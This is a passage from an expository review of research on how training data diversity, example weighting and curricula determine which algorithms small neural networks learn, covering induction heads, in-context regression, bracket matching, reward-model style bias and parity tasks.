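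The shortcut gives the right answer on all the training data, however varied the gaps are. Extra sequences with equal gaps still help, unlike extra CoinRun levels with the coin at the end, because this network has to learn a separate link for each length rather than a single "copy from the middle" rule. This fits RASP-L, which leaves out finding the middle of the input.

### What the first gradient step strengthens

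Before training, the simplified network spreads its attention evenly, so each of the 2ℓ + 3 positions gets a weight of 1/(2ℓ + 3). The first gradient step on the attention weights is proportional to this number. A sequence with gap ℓ strengthens two links by about that amount:

- a positional link from position 2ℓ + 3 to position ℓ + 2
- a content link from the trigger to any token that comes right after the same trigger

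Only sequences with gap ℓ strengthen the positional link for that gap, so that link gains q(ℓ)/(2ℓ + 3) on average. All sequences strengthen the content link, whatever their gap, so it gains the sum of these values over all gaps. The ratio of the strongest positional link to the content link is therefore roughly R.

With n triggers, each sequence strengthens only its own trigger's content link, so each content link is 1/n as strong. The positional links keep their full strength because all triggers share the same positions. The threshold for R therefore falls as 1/n.

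The trained weights show this shift. In a network trained with two triggers and only gap 3, the link from position 9 to position 5 was strong and the content links were weak. A network trained with gaps from 3 to 8 had several weaker positional links, and its content links dominated. Both networks had both mechanisms, so variety changed the balance between them.

### Longer sequences or more gaps

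Suppose there are four triggers, the threshold is 1/4, and all gaps in the range are equally common. If the shortest gap is 1, the range must extend to 31 before R falls to 1/4. If the shortest gap is 4, it only needs to extend to 10. In general, the number of gaps needed grows exponentially with the number of triggers when the shortest gap is 1, but only linearly when the shortest gap is about as large as the number of triggers.

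Longer sequences take more computation, however, because attention scales with the square of the length. Kawata and colleagues found the distribution that needs the least computation per example, in which each gap's share is proportional to its length, up to a gap of n. For four triggers, gaps of 1, 2, 3 and 4 get shares of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Every q(ℓ)/ℓ is then 0.1, which makes R exactly 1/4. The average squared gap is 10, compared with 53 for equal shares from 4 to 10 and 336 for equal shares from 1 to 31.

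This calculation leaves out the number of training examples. In their theorem for finite training sets, the attention step requires a number of examples proportional to the number of equally common gaps, so more variety requires more examples even if the sequences stay short.

The theorem also relies on strong simplifications. The network has one layer, and its input already includes the identity of the previous token, so half of the induction head is built in. Each of its two weight matrices is trained with a single large gradient step. To test the result under ordinary training, the team trained a three-layer transformer with the standard optimizer AdamW, adjusting all the weights together. As the range of gaps widened, accuracy on unequal gaps rose and the network copied from the middle less often, though the transition was less sharp than in the simplified network. The drop in copying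 from the middle is good evidence that the shortcut weakened, but weaker evidence that an induction head replaced it.

Two other studies look at larger models. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) uses transformers with the settings of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and varies the number of examples, the vocabulary, the number of rules, and the share of tokens that always play the same role in a pattern. It reports that diversity leads models to develop heads that represent a token's role instead of its identity. In language models from the Pythia family, *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that the most influential 10% of training samples accounted for up to half of the total influence on induction heads, which suggests that re-weighting text could strengthen these heads.

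### How many tasks before a network stops recalling them?

Copying is a simple form of in-context learning, in which a model adapts to examples in its input without changing its weights. Here, variety can mean the number of different tasks in training. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied this number while keeping the kind of task the same.

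Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The network saw up to 16 pairs (x, y), where x was a random list of eight numbers and y was the sum of the products of matching entries in w and x, plus noise. It had to use the earlier pairs to predict y for a new x. Training used a fixed set of tasks but generated new pairs each time.

There are two ideal ways to make these predictions. The memorizing predictor compares the pairs with every training task and averages the tasks, giving most weight to those that fit best. The general predictor is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates w from the pairs alone:

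estimate of w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where X contains the inputs seen so far, y their answers, σ² the variance of the noise, and I is the identity matrix. In a one-number version, suppose that the training tasks were w = 1 and w = 3 and that the network now sees the pair x = 1, y = 5. With σ² = 0.25, as in the study, the memorizing predictor answers almost exactly 3, the nearer of its two tasks. Ridge regression answers 5/1.25 = 4 and gets closer to 5 as more pairs arrive.

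With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer performed like the memorizing predictor and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, it became more like ridge regression. To locate the change, Raventós and colleagues trained on more sequences without adding tasks. The extra training moved the network's predictions further from ridge regression when there were up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, but closer to it when there were 2¹⁵ (32,768) or more. They call the point between these numbers a task-diversity threshold.

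The transformer's success above the threshold is surprising because the memorizing predictor has the lowest possible training loss. The transformer does worse on its training tasks than it could, but gains the ability to solve new ones. Imprecise memory does not explain this. The researchers blurred the memorizing predictor's stored tasks by the amount that worked best on new tasks, and the transformer still did better than this predictor.

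The threshold was lower for a smaller transformer, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. It roughly doubled each time the number of entries in w doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32, whereas the number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of entries. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but also made performance worse.

Raventós and colleagues compared the network's predictions with those of the two ideal predictors, but did not examine how the network calculated its own. A network whose predictions closely match those of ridge regression may or may not use anything like the ridge formula to make them.

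### Four algorithms for one prediction task

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) examined both behaviour and mechanism in a simpler setting. They used Markov chains, random processes in which the probabilities of the next token depend only on the current token. Each chain had ten tokens and its own table of probabilities. They trained two-layer transformers on between 8 and 1,024 chains and tested them on new chains.

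Suppose a network has seen A B A B A C A B A. Single-token frequencies favour A as the next token, since it makes up five of the nine tokens. Pair frequencies favour B, which followed A three times out of four. A network can predict directly from either statistic, or use it to recognise which training chain produced the sequence and then recall that chain's probabilities. This makes four algorithms, and networks went through regimes matching each of them. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* had reported the same regimes in 2024, and Gibson and colleagues added an account of the circuits behind them.

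| Regime | Basis of the prediction | First-layer attention | Second-layer attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token inference | Token frequencies in the sequence | Spread over the sequence | No distinctive pattern |
| Single-token memorizing | A stored chain, recognised by token frequencies | Spread over the sequence | No distinctive pattern |
| Pair inference | What followed earlier occurrences of the current token | On the previous token | On the tokens that followed those occurrences |
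| Pair memorizing | A stored chain, recognised by pairs | On the previous token | Spread over the sequence |

Pair inference uses a statistical version of the induction head that averages over all earlier matches. The two single-token regimes share an attention pattern, so distinguishing them requires comparing their predictions or examining the rest of the circuit. The current token has almost no effect on the output in single-token inference, whereas in single-token memorizing the MLP layers combine it with the frequencies to retrieve the right probabilities.

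To trace the circuits, the researchers ablated one connection at a time and measured how much the predictions changed. In the pair-memorizing circuit, the first layer turns each pair of neighbouring tokens into a code. The second attention layer averages these codes into a single list of numbers that identifies the chain, and the last MLP layer uses this list and the current token to recall the probabilities. When the researchers inserted the list from a chain B sequence while the network was reading chain A, the network predicted according to chain B, which is strong evidence that it uses the list to identify the chain.

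The account is less complete for networks trained on 64 or 128 chains. Their traced memorizing circuit performed poorly on its own, and adding more connections helped only a little, although inserting lists still worked.

Memorization here is about as easy to interpret as inference, so more variety replaced one describable algorithm with another. Good performance on new chains also doesn't prove that a network has an induction head. Gibson and colleagues built a simplified model that could only average codes for pairs. With enough chains and a long enough list, it learned to predict new chains almost as well as ideal pair inference.

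### A race, then a limit on memory

Networks almost always began with single-token inference. With few chains, they switched to single-token memorizing and then gradually to pair memorizing. With more than about 94 chains, they abruptly learned pair inference instead.

Gibson and colleagues explain the threshold of 94 chains as a race between forming an induction head and memorizing the chains. The induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, but memorizing takes longer with more of them. Whichever circuit first predicts well gets more influence on the output and therefore more of the gradient, which slows the other. The researchers tested this by changing the two speeds. Slowing the growth of attention to the previous token, which delays the induction head, roughly doubled the threshold. Telling the network which chain it was reading, which speeds up memorizing,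 raised it about tenfold. Near the threshold, the training distribution does not determine which algorithm the network learns. Of 64 networks trained on the same 94 chains from different random starts, some formed an induction head early and the rest did not form one during the experiment.

The induction head appears suddenly because its two parts, a first layer that stores the previous token and a second layer that looks for matches, hardly help without each other. Weak regularities in the data start both parts growing. For example, a random chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the token it produced two steps earlier, which encourages attention to the previous token. In a simplified model, removing this regularity made that attention grow more slowly at first. A detail of the data can therefore affect when an algorithm appears even if the finished algorithm doesn't use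 it.

Above 94 chains, pair inference often gave way to pair memorizing as networks kept lowering their training loss. The time this took rose steeply with the number of chains, and the researchers extrapolated that it would become infinite at about 7,000. Another estimate, based on the share of chains that networks had memorized, gave about 5,000. In their simplified model, the main limits on memorizing were the length of the list that identifies the chain and the ability of the last MLP layer to turn that list into probabilities. Beyond this second threshold, networks apparently cannot memorize more chains, so the induction head should remain.

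The general algorithm also needs more context. With 128 chains, an ideal pair-memorizing predictor comes close to its best performance after about 100 tokens. Ideal pair inference needs about 10,000 tokens to become comparable, because it must estimate every probability from the sequence itself. Memorizing is therefore the better algorithm for a model that will only be used on chains it was trained on.

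### Fit against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, offer a more general account of when networks memorize tasks. They treat a network as weighing two predictors, one memorizing and one general, by how well each fits the training data and how complex it is:

log-odds of memorizing = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK

N is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average training loss is. ΔK is the memorizing predictor's complexity minus the other predictor's, with each complexity first raised to a power β. Complexity was estimated from how small each predictor's code and data could be compressed. The memorizing predictor stores every task, so its complexity grows with the number of tasks. The network's prediction should be an average of the two predictors' predictions, weighted by these odds.

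Early in training, N is small, so complexity dominates and the simpler, general predictor wins. The fit term grows with training and eventually favours memorizing, unless the two predictors fit almost equally well. The switch should come when the terms are equal:

N = (ΔK / γΔL)^(1/(1−α))

Suppose, for illustration, that α is 1/2. If extra tasks double ΔK and halve ΔL, the switch happens after 16 times as much training. Adding tasks should therefore delay memorizing more than proportionally, and close to the switch, a small change in the number of tasks should change the network's behaviour sharply.

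The team tested these predictions on regression, a classification task, and a task of estimating an urn's contents from a series of draws. They fitted only three numbers, α, β and γ, to each set of training runs. For regression, the formula explained 97% of the variance in the networks' predictions on average. The delay in the urn task grew faster than the number of tasks, as predicted. Wider networks memorized more, and their fitted penalty for complexity was smaller.

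These are impressive results for three fitted numbers, but the formula doesn't use the network's weights, so it can't show which circuits the network uses. A network could produce a weighted average of two predictors with two separate circuits or with one circuit that does something in between. Compressed file size may also be a poor guide to how hard a predictor is for a transformer to implement, as Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge. The formula gives the same answer for every random start, so it cannot explain why networks trained on the same 94 chains turned out differently.

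The account conflicts with Raventós and colleagues' finding that, with many tasks, further training brings a network closer to the general predictor. They also found that training a small transformer four times as long did not move the threshold. Wurgaft and colleagues, however, found a slow drift towards memorizing even with many tasks. Both findings may be right if the limit on memory that Gibson and colleagues describe also applies here, with drift below the limit and none above it, but no one has measured such a limit for the regression task.

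Longer training favours memorizing in the in-context tasks, whereas in modular addition, longer training with weight decay favoured the general rule. This is because memorizing gives better predictions in the in-context tasks, even on new sequences, as long as they come from training tasks.

### General strategies that fade

The same reversal can happen when both strategies solve the training task. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained 12-layer transformers to label images of handwritten characters. Each sequence contained eight labelled images followed by one to classify, and three of the eight showed the same character as the final image. A network could copy the label from those three images or memorize each character's label, which stayed the same throughout training.

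The researchers measured copying by giving the characters new labels, which the network could find only in the sequence. Accuracy on this test rose and then slowly fell while the training loss kept decreasing, so monitoring the loss alone would not reveal the fall. An earlier study with the same set-up did not show the fall because training ended too soon.

With the total number of images fixed at 256,000, networks copied better and for longer when trained on 12,800 characters with 20 images each than on 1,600 characters with 160 images each. Making some characters moderately more common than others delayed both the rise and the fall of copying, but when the imbalance was extreme, copying never appeared.

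A moderate penalty on squared weights seemed to stop the fading for as long as the experiments ran. This suggests that copying needs smaller weights than memorizing, much as the general rule did in modular addition. But the penalized networks memorized few or no labels, while large language models need to both copy and memorize. The team did not test large language models, but they suggest that the large vocabulary and uneven word frequencies of natural text may have delayed any fading in them.

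Some of the same researchers later looked for the mechanism in two-layer transformers without MLP layers (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*). They found that the late strategy was a mixture in which the network had memorised each character's label but output it only if that label appeared somewhere in the sequence. When they swapped the labels of the two characters in a sequence, networks early in training copied the swapped label, while fully trained networks gave the memorised one.

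The induction heads in the second layer stayed almost the same through this change, while the first-layer heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position. The researchers gave networks from different stages of training the final weights of the second half, and behaviour stayed nearly the same for all but the earliest stage. Freezing the first half prevented the change of strategy. A head that looks like an induction head is therefore not enough to show that a network is copying from context. The late strategy is probably also harder to read, since 12,800 memorised associations share eight heads and there is preliminary evidence of superposition.

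Copying and memorizing both use the second layer, so training data that rules out memorizing can make networks learn copying more slowly. When labels changed at random between sequences, only copying worked, but networks took much longer to learn it. They learned it quickly when given second-layer weights from an ordinary run. The ordinary data had apparently helped build a layer that both strategies could use.

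Singh and colleagues then looked for data that would make copying last. They reasoned that copying fades because matching two different images of a character is imperfect, whereas a memorised label is fixed. So they made the relevant image in the sequence identical to the one being classified. Copying then persisted in the small networks and showed no sign of fading in 12-layer ones. Less variety within each sequence made copying last in this experiment, even though variety among a character's images helps it emerge.

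## Matching brackets: choosing examples to select an algorithm

In the copying experiments, researchers chose new training data by reasoning about the task. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) instead try to calculate which data to use, based on measurements of networks that have already learned one of two algorithms. Their main test is a bracket-matching task in which two simple rules give the same answer on every training example.

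### Two rules, one training set

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, designed the task. A small transformer reads a string of up to 40 brackets and answers true or false. Two rules get every training string right:

- **Equal-Count** accepts a string if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
- **Nested** also requires that, counting from the left, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones.

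| String | Equal-Count | Nested | Where such strings appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | true | true | Training |
| `((()` | false | false | Training |
| `)(` | true | false | Test only |

The string `)(` distinguishes the rules because it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but closes a bracket before opening one. Li and colleagues tested their networks on 1,000 such strings and defined accuracy as the share that a network rejects, so a pure Equal-Count network scores 0% and a pure Nested network scores 100%.

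They trained 270 networks, varying the number of layers and attention heads, the weight decay, the random initialization and the order of the training examples. All reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings from the training distribution. On the separating strings, 66 networks scored 0% and 28 scored 90% or more, but only three followed Nested perfectly.

Depth made a large difference. Of the 90 one-layer networks, 61 scored 0% and none learned Nested. No two-layer network scored 0%, and three-layer networks varied widely. The number of heads had no significant effect. Weight decay made networks of the same depth behave more alike, but it favoured Equal-Count in one- and three-layer networks and Nested in two-layer ones. In modular addition, weight decay seemed to favour the simpler algorithm, but here which rule is simpler apparently depends on the architecture. Changing only the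 random initialisation or the order of the examples could also move accuracy by more than 90 percentage points.

Eighteen one-layer networks, all trained without weight decay, followed neither rule on the separating strings. They accepted a string if it began with an opening bracket, a rule that would have failed on the training data. Li and colleagues suspect the rule is left over from early training, and that the networks learned to override it only on the kinds of string they saw in training.

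### Simplicity as slack

To steer between the rules, Wang and Murfet need a measure of how simple each solution is. They use the local learning coefficient, which describes how much the weights can vary before the loss rises. Take all the weight settings near a solution whose loss is within ε of its minimum, and halve ε. The coefficient λ is the number of times that the volume of these settings halves as a result:

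λ = log₂(volume for ε / volume for ε/2), as ε approaches zero

Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and its loss is a² + b². The settings with a loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so halving ε halves the area, and λ is 1. If the loss is just a², then b can take any value, and the settings form a strip of width 2√ε. Halving ε divides that width by √2, so λ is 1/2. The second solution is simpler in this sense because more settings give a low loss.

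The coefficient matters because of a result about Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights instead of picking one. The resulting distribution is the posterior. With n training examples, the odds of solution A against solution B are roughly

log-odds of A = n(L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) ln n

where L is the loss. If both solutions fit the data equally well, the first term is zero and the solution with the lower coefficient wins. With 200,000 examples, as in the bracket task, a difference of 1/2 already gives odds of about 450 to 1. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies the same reasoning to grokking. The idea resembles circuit efficiency, but it measures simplicity by slack instead of by the size of the weights.

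Changing the training data can change each solution's coefficient even if both still fit perfectly. A trainer could therefore make an unwanted algorithm less likely by adding examples that raise its coefficient.

### From examples to structure and back

Wang and Murfet use susceptibilities to find such examples, a method that *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapted from physics. In physics, a susceptibility can measure how strongly a material's magnetization responds to a magnetic field. Here it measures how some aspect of a network's internal structure responds when one training example counts slightly more.

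Estimating it does not require retraining. The researchers make many small random changes to the trained weights, favouring changes that keep the loss low. For each altered network they record a structural measurement φ, the loss ℓ on the example and the average loss L. The susceptibility is then

χ = −covariance of φ and (ℓ − L)

The minus sign is there because giving an example more weight makes the altered networks that do badly on it less probable, which lowers the average φ if those networks tend to have a high φ. In the bracket task, φ is the rise in loss near a solution, and its average is proportional to the estimated learning coefficient. A positive χ therefore means more copies of a string would make that solution more complex.

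The susceptibilities form a table, also written χ, with a row for each structural measurement and a column for each training example. For small changes,

dμ = χ dh

where dh lists the changes in how much each example counts and dμ lists the resulting changes in the average measurements. Patterning solves this equation in the other direction:

dh = χ†dμ

Now dμ is the change the trainer wants, and χ†, the pseudo-inverse of the table, gives the smallest change to the data, by sum of squares, that should achieve it. Suppose there is one measurement and two examples, with susceptibilities of 3 and 1, and the trainer wants to raise the measurement by 1. Many combinations of weight changes would do this, but the smallest raises the examples' weights by 0.3 and 0.1, since 3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 = 1.

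For brackets, the two measurements are the coefficients of the Nested and Equal-Count solutions. To favour Nested, the trainer aims to lower the Nested coefficient and raise the Equal-Count coefficient by the same amount. If the two rows of the table are uncorrelated and equally large, the trainer does this by changing each string's weight in proportion to its Equal-Count susceptibility minus its Nested susceptibility.

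### Almost nested and almost equal

Wang and Murfet used this difference as a guide and did not apply the calculated weights directly. They measured susceptibilities for 1,024 training strings on 30 of Li and colleagues' networks. They then compared the three networks that scored highest on separating strings with the three that scored lowest, and looked for a pattern in the strings with the largest differences. Two types stood out:

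- **Almost nested:** a properly nested string followed by two extra closing brackets, such as `(())))`. These should raise the coefficient of Nested.
- **Almost equal:** a string whose counts differ by two and in which closing brackets are in the lead at least as much as opening ones, such as `))()`. These should raise the coefficient of Equal-Count.

Both rules reject both types, so the network cannot learn from the new examples which rule is right. The researchers generated thousands more and replaced other false examples with them. They then trained 100 networks on each dataset.

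| Training data | Mean accuracy on separating strings | Coefficient of Equal-Count networks | Coefficient of Nested networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 | – | – |
| More almost-nested strings | 0.004 | Hardly changed | Rose |
| More almost-equal strings | 0.497 | Fell slightly | Fell a lot |

As planned, adding almost-nested strings made Nested more complex but not Equal-Count, and all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. Adding almost-equal strings made networks more likely to learn Nested, though this was still far from certain. The researchers point out that adding almost-nested strings may have a larger effect because they are much rarer in the original data, with about 500 in every 100,000 random strings, compared with 3,700 almost-equal ones.

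The second intervention was supposed to raise the coefficient of Equal-Count, but both coefficients fell. Nested benefited because its coefficient fell further. Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes were too large for an equation that holds only for tiny ones. They had removed 67,100 of the 100,000 false examples to make room. The result still fits the claim that networks tend towards the solution with the lower coefficient, but it counts against the claim that susceptibilities can predict how a large change in the data will affect those coefficients.

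There may also be a simpler explanation. Many almost-equal strings break the Nested rule early, whereas a network that counts must detect a difference of only two. Almost-nested strings obey the Nested rule until the last two brackets, which removes the advantage of detecting a violation early. A person might have thought of both types of string without measuring anything. The experiment compares the new datasets only with the original one, so it can't show how much using the susceptibilities improves on a sensible guess.

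### The right rule, but not the expected circuit

Wang and Murfet classified the retrained networks only by their answers, so their results don't show whether the networks that follow Nested contain a readable circuit for it.

Using only training-like strings, Li and colleagues searched the two- and three-layer networks for heads whose attention separates positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones from all other positions. Of the networks with such a head, 96% rejected most of the separating strings. The head looks like the mechanism behind the rule, since a single position with more closing than opening brackets shows that a string is not nested.

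The researchers then made every head attend equally to all earlier positions, which removes any such pattern. Some networks had heads that always attended to the violations, and their accuracy on separating strings fell, as expected. Other networks had heads that attended either to violations or to non-violations, depending on the balance of brackets at the end of the string, and their accuracy rose. Heads of this second kind were a good predictor that a network followed Nested, even though they made it follow the rule less well. Weight decay made them more common.

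On ordinary strings, the same ablation lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average, so a test on familiar data would have missed both effects. Li and colleagues also studied networks that turn English statements into questions. They again found heads that predicted which rule a network would follow, but removing those heads changed almost nothing. This result supports an earlier warning in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) that attention patterns alone are too flexible to reveal the algorithm, even for simple bracket languages.

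### Turning induction heads up and down

In their second experiment, Wang and Murfet targeted a known circuit in a language model with 3 million parameters. The model has two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP layers. Baker and colleagues had measured the susceptibility of each head in this model to individual tokens. The second-strongest pattern in their table linked repeated sequences in the text to the induction heads.

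According to the equation, re-weighting tokens by how strongly they show the pattern should strengthen or weaken this circuit. Wang and Murfet multiplied the loss on the tokens that showed it most strongly by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models with each setting.

| Weight on repeated-sequence tokens | Induction heads | Loss on the original text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none formed | Highest |
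| 1 (ordinary training) | Usually one, sometimes two | Lowest |
| 2 | Formed earlier and were stronger | In between |
| 4 | Formed earlier and were stronger, often three | In between |

With one model trained per setting, every departure from ordinary training raised the loss, so a stronger circuit did not make a better model. Setting the weight to 0 affected more than the induction circuit, because it also changed how the heads responded to other patterns, such as numbers and parts of words.

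The result is less surprising than the one for brackets, because a model is unlikely to develop heads for predicting repetitions if training doesn't reward those predictions. It does show that the measurements can identify the relevant tokens in ordinary text. However, calculating the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the model once. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall for larger models, because the computation needed for training grows faster with model size than the computation needed for the measurements.

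### What the method takes for granted

For the bracket task, patterning required networks that had learned each solution, which Li and colleagues had already supplied. If ordinary training produces only the shortcut, there is no network with the intended algorithm to measure. A trainer could create one by adding separating examples to the data, but could then simply keep those examples in the training set. In CoinRun, a small share of such examples fixed most of the moved-coin failure. Patterning is therefore most useful when the intended algorithm sometimes appears by chance and separating examples are hard to obtain in large numbers.

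The method also assumes that ordinary training finds the solutions that the Bayesian posterior favours. *Math for AI safety* notes that the theory is exact only for Bayesian learning and does not directly cover gradient descent. Wang and Murfet call this link a hypothesis and count their own results as evidence for it. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) offers partial theoretical support by showing that a noisy version of gradient descent drifts towards solutions with more slack.

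The bracket networks give some reason to doubt that ordinary training always reaches the rule the posterior favours. With 200,000 examples, the formula predicts overwhelming odds for one rule unless the two coefficients are almost equal. Yet some networks trained on the original data learned one rule and some learned the other, depending on their random initialisation and the order of the examples.

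The measurements also have problems. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) warns that estimates of the learning coefficient may be systematically biased and that the theory behind the sampling method has gaps. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) notes that susceptibilities describe a posterior around the current weights, which may differ from what happens when training continues.

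### A test on a reward model

The main follow-up, *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), applies patterning to a much larger network, a reward model with 9 billion parameters. A reward model scores a language model's answers and is trained on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Reward models often favour long or heavily formatted answers because length and formatting correlate with quality in the training pairs.

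The researchers used a benchmark that separates style from correctness. The longer or more formatted answer is the better one in its easy pairs and the worse one in its hard pairs. They aimed to raise the loss on easy pairs and lower it on normal and hard ones, and used the equation to turn this target into a weight for each of 74,508 training pairs. For the roughly 5% of pairs with negative weights, they swapped the better and worse answers.

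| Benchmark pairs | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (style favours the better answer) | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Normal (same style) | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Hard (style favours the worse answer) | 42.4% | 56.6% |

The gap between easy and hard pairs shrank from 45 points to 17, so the model relied less on style. But accuracy did not improve on the normal pairs, where style cannot help, so there is no sign that the model became better at judging content. The target and the test both came from the same benchmark. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points on a second benchmark, which the researchers had consulted when choosing the target.

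As a side effect, the method also lowered accuracy on easy pairs by 44 points for harmless questions that sound dangerous. Wang and colleagues inspected the weights and found that the method had strongly reduced the influence of 2,112 training pairs in which the worse answer was a short refusal and the better one was at least twice as long. When they reset those weights to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank to 13 points and the gain on hard pairs remained. This test could have refuted the explanation that reducing the weights of these pairs caused most of the drop, but the result supported it. The explanation identifies which training data mattered, but doesn't describe how the network works internally.

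This version of patterning needs only a benchmark on which the unwanted behaviour shows, not a network of each kind. But it measures losses on groups of questions rather than anything tied to internal structure, so it can't show which algorithm the new model uses or whether anyone could understand that algorithm.

Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on high-end processors, but the weights could be reused in other models without new measurements. They raised accuracy on hard pairs by 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter model of the same family and by 13.6 points in a 27-billion-parameter one, but by only 2.8 points in a model from another family.

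### Tracing a circuit to its training text

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* uses influence functions to trace a circuit back to the training text that contributed to it. An influence function estimates how much a score would change if one training example were given slightly more weight in training. It combines the gradient of the example's loss, the gradient of the score and the curvature of the loss. The score is usually the model's loss on a test question, but the paper used the strength of one attention head and included only that head's weights in the calculation.

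The researchers then retrained Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters to check the estimates. Leaving out the most influential examples, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the induction heads. Repeating those examples made the heads form sooner. Leaving out or repeating randomly chosen examples had little effect. Examples that influenced one induction head also affected the others, which suggests that they act on the mechanism in general.

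Much of the influential text was highly repetitive, including XML tags, LaTeX code, database entries and meaningless strings of repeated characters. Someone cleaning a training set for quality might well delete such text, which could slow the formation of a useful circuit.

These changes affected when the heads formed more than whether they did. Models trained with and without the influential examples eventually reached similar scores, and the heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the examples during the critical period. Wang and Murfet, by contrast, almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming, probably because they removed the loss on strongly repetitive tokens throughout training. The Pythia experiments removed only a limited set of examples for a limited time, and since repetition occurs throughout ordinary text, the remaining data would still favour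 the same circuit.

The researchers also had a language model describe the patterns in the 2,000 most influential examples and write programs to generate similar text. Adding this text raised induction scores by 10% to 16%, with no detectable loss of general ability. The largest model's score rose by 9.8% with text based on the smallest model's examples, but by only 2.6% with text based on its own. In the smallest model, generated text worked better than influential natural text for up to 50,000 added examples. Natural text worked better at 100,000, which the researchers attribute to its greater variety.

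## The order of training: curricula that help and curricula that harm

In the bracket experiments, changing the random order of the same examples could lead a network to learn a different rule. A curriculum replaces the random order with a planned one, usually from simple examples to harder ones. Researchers have mostly studied whether curricula speed up learning, and few experiments test whether they make the learned algorithm easier to interpret.

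### Finding the bits that matter

In a parity task, a network must compute whether the number of 1s among certain chosen bits of a string is even or odd, but it isn't told which bits were chosen. Suppose they are the first three of ten, and each bit is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. Knowing bit 1 doesn't help predict the answer, because the other two chosen bits are equally likely to make the total even or odd. Knowing both bits 1 and 2 doesn't help either, because the answer still depends on bit 3. Gradient descent relies on partial clues, so at first it has almost no signal to learn from.

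If 1s are rare, single bits become informative. In a string with only one 1, the answer is "odd" exactly when that 1 is in a chosen place. To measure this, write each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1, so that the parity of k chosen bits is their product. If the average value of a bit is μ, the covariance between a bit and the answer is

μ^(k−1) − μ^(k+1) for a chosen bit, and 0 for any other

If the bits are fair coin tosses, μ is 0 and no bit stands out. If each bit is 1 a quarter of the time, μ is 0.5, and with three chosen bits, each of those three has a covariance of about 0.19.

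*Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) studies data made up mostly of uniformly random bit strings, with a small share of sparse strings containing few 1s. The curriculum uses only the sparse strings at first and then all the data. With this curriculum, a two-layer network can provably learn the parity of any fixed number of bits in a number of steps roughly proportional to the string length d. Without it, a network of similar size needs at least about d² steps if the parity involves six or more bits and the sparse share is below about 1/d⁴. For strings of 100 bits, that is one sparse string in 100 million. The curriculum result assumes that the layers are trained one at a time with a special loss, and the lower bound covers only gradient descent with added noise.

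In the proof, the first phase leaves the first-layer weights for the chosen bits close to one fixed value and all others close to zero. A person could therefore read the chosen bits directly from the weights. But the proof does not show whether a network that learned the same parity from examples in random order would be harder to read.

Abbe and colleagues also trained ordinary networks with four hidden layers on a parity of 5 bits out of 100. The networks needed more steps as sparse strings became rarer, unless they were trained with the curriculum, which kept the number of steps the same. The curriculum slowed learning when half the data were sparse, and it barely helped with one target that added a two-bit parity to a six-bit one. The curriculum networks also spent more of their training on sparse strings, so order was not the only difference. For modular sums with many terms, examples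 with many zeros helped even when they were mixed in throughout training.

### When simple tasks make a compound one learnable

A mixture of tasks can create a curriculum without anyone setting an order. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, gave networks strings of 64 bits plus four control bits that selected the task. When one control bit was on, the task was to compute the parity of its own group of four bits. When all four were on, the task was to compute the parity of all 16 bits in those groups.

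27 of 40 networks learned the compound task within two billion examples when the five tasks were equally common. None of the 40 networks trained only on the compound task learned it, even though they saw up to five times as many examples of it. The networks trained on the mixture learned the simple tasks first. This probably helped because they then only had to combine four answers they could already compute, which is much easier than finding a 16-bit parity directly.

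Depth helped, as this explanation predicts. Only 19 networks with one hidden layer succeeded, compared with 27 with two, and the 19 took much longer. But the mixture also helped the networks with one hidden layer, which have no later layer to combine the answers, so some of the benefit must have another source.

The researchers then tested whether they could separate skills inside a network. They trained networks on two families of tasks that used different bits, each with three simple tasks and a compound one. They pruned neurons to remove one compound task and keep the other, then briefly retrained the networks on the one they kept. The networks could often still partly do the unwanted task, so the two skills shared neurons. The amount of sharing varied greatly between random starts.

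Adding a penalty during training largely solved this problem. The penalty takes the square root of the sum of each neuron's squared weights and adds up the results. Unlike ordinary weight decay, it keeps steadily shrinking a neuron's weights even when they are already small, so it can switch whole neurons off. After 10,000 more steps on the wanted task with this penalty, Michaud and colleagues could prune more neurons, and the unwanted skill did not come back.

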